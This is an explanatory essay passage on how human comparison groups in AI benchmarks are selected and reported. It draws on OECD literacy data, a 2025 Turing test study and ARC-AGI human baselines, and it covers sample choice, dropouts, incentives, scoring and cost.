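Large surveys show how much the term "well-educated" can change the result. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies for *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive in a Changing World?* (2024).

On average across the participating OECD countries, 26% of adults were at or below the lowest numbered level in literacy, and 25% were in numeracy. People at that level can understand short texts and do simple sums with whole numbers or money, but they may struggle with a long page or a calculation that takes several steps. Only 12% of adults reached the top two levels in literacy, and 14% did in numeracy.

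A machine that could read reliably at the next level up, but no higher, would outperform about a quarter of these adults, though a university would consider it a poor reader. The result also depends on which country's adults it is compared with. The average literacy score was 260 across the OECD, 296 in Finland and 218 in Chile, so a machine that scored 260 would be worse than the average Finn and better than the average Chilean.

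Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a human sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This choice would also affect the result. Suppose that a fifth of a country's adults don't have that education, and that a machine scores at the median of those who do. If it also outperforms everyone in the excluded fifth, it beats 20% + (0.5 × 80%) = 60% of all adults, compared with 50% of the sample.

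A test that requires fluent reading has to exclude people who can't read it, so restricting the sample isn't wrong. But if a company advertised this result as "average human performance", its average would leave out one adult in five. METR's time horizons, by contrast, come from skilled workers, so a machine that only matches those workers is already better than most people at the same tasks.

### Who judges, and who is the other human?

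In a Turing test, people affect the result both as judges and as the machine's competitors. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran one in 2025 and described it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each round lasted five minutes. The participants were undergraduates at the university and people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies.

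The judges picked GPT-4.5 over the actual human 73% of the time when it was prompted to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang. This means that the model was better than these particular people at matching what these judges expected a person to sound like in a short chat, not that it was more human or more intelligent. The same judges might have done better after an hour, and judges who study language models for a living would probably have asked different questions.

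Without the persona, the judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time. Whether that is a pass depends on the standard. The judges were right 64% of the time, which is below the maximum of 70% that Turing predicted. But if passing means that judges can't tell the machine from a person, 36% is too low, because the share should be close to 50%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%, which fails by either standard.

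### What a fair baseline has to report

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm claims about how models compare with people, although developers often call their models superhuman. They offer a checklist for designing and reporting baselines.

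A description of a human comparison group should start with who the people were. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software that helps models reason about what they see, uses human scores from three tests. The scores for ARC-AGI-3 come from members of the public in San Francisco, those for a collection of computer games from 106 people recruited through Prolific, and those for a set of visual puzzles from 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree. The paper describes each group, so readers can see that "human" means something different in each case, which a chart with three identical lines labelled "human" would hide.

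A description of the group should also cover people who signed up and didn't finish. Only 70% of those who registered for the ARC-AGI-2 sessions showed up. In *H-ARC*, some of the online workers dropped out, so the researchers estimated how they might have done. The average with three attempts was 64.2%, but these estimates put it anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%. ARC-AGI-3 excludes plays of 30 actions or fewer and sessions in which people rushed through with little effort. There are good reasons for these exclusions, but they probably raise the human score, so readers need to know how many there were. The number of participants can also be unclear. The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives 486, while ARC Prize's announcement of the data gives 458.

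The sessions were rushed because of how ARC Prize paid participants. They earned $5 for each game they finished during a fixed 90-minute session, so someone stuck on a hard level could often earn more by switching to an easier game. Moving on was a sensible response to this incentive, though the researchers think those participants misunderstood it. The same people might have scored higher in a longer session with fewer games.

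Ten people per game is also a small sample. If five out of ten finish a game, the share of similar people who could finish it might be anything from about a quarter to three quarters. The average over many games is more precise, but a claim that a model beats people at one game needs either a larger group or a margin of error. Publishing the spread of individual scores also helps, because readers can then compare the model with the median, the top tenth or the best person instead of accepting the developer's choice.

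People and machines need the same scoring rule. A fair table for ARC-AGI-3 would put the average person's 48% in the same column as the models' scores and report separately that at least two people finished every game. It would also state the time limit, the memory and tools available, and how much each side had practiced.

Cost belongs in the table too. The Provider Adapter run at maximum effort cost $17,332 for 55 hidden games, or about $315 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The claim that Astra has reached human level on ARC-AGI-3 is easier to check when restated with all these details: with its earlier reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median San Francisco tester who completed them, at roughly 25 times the cost per game.
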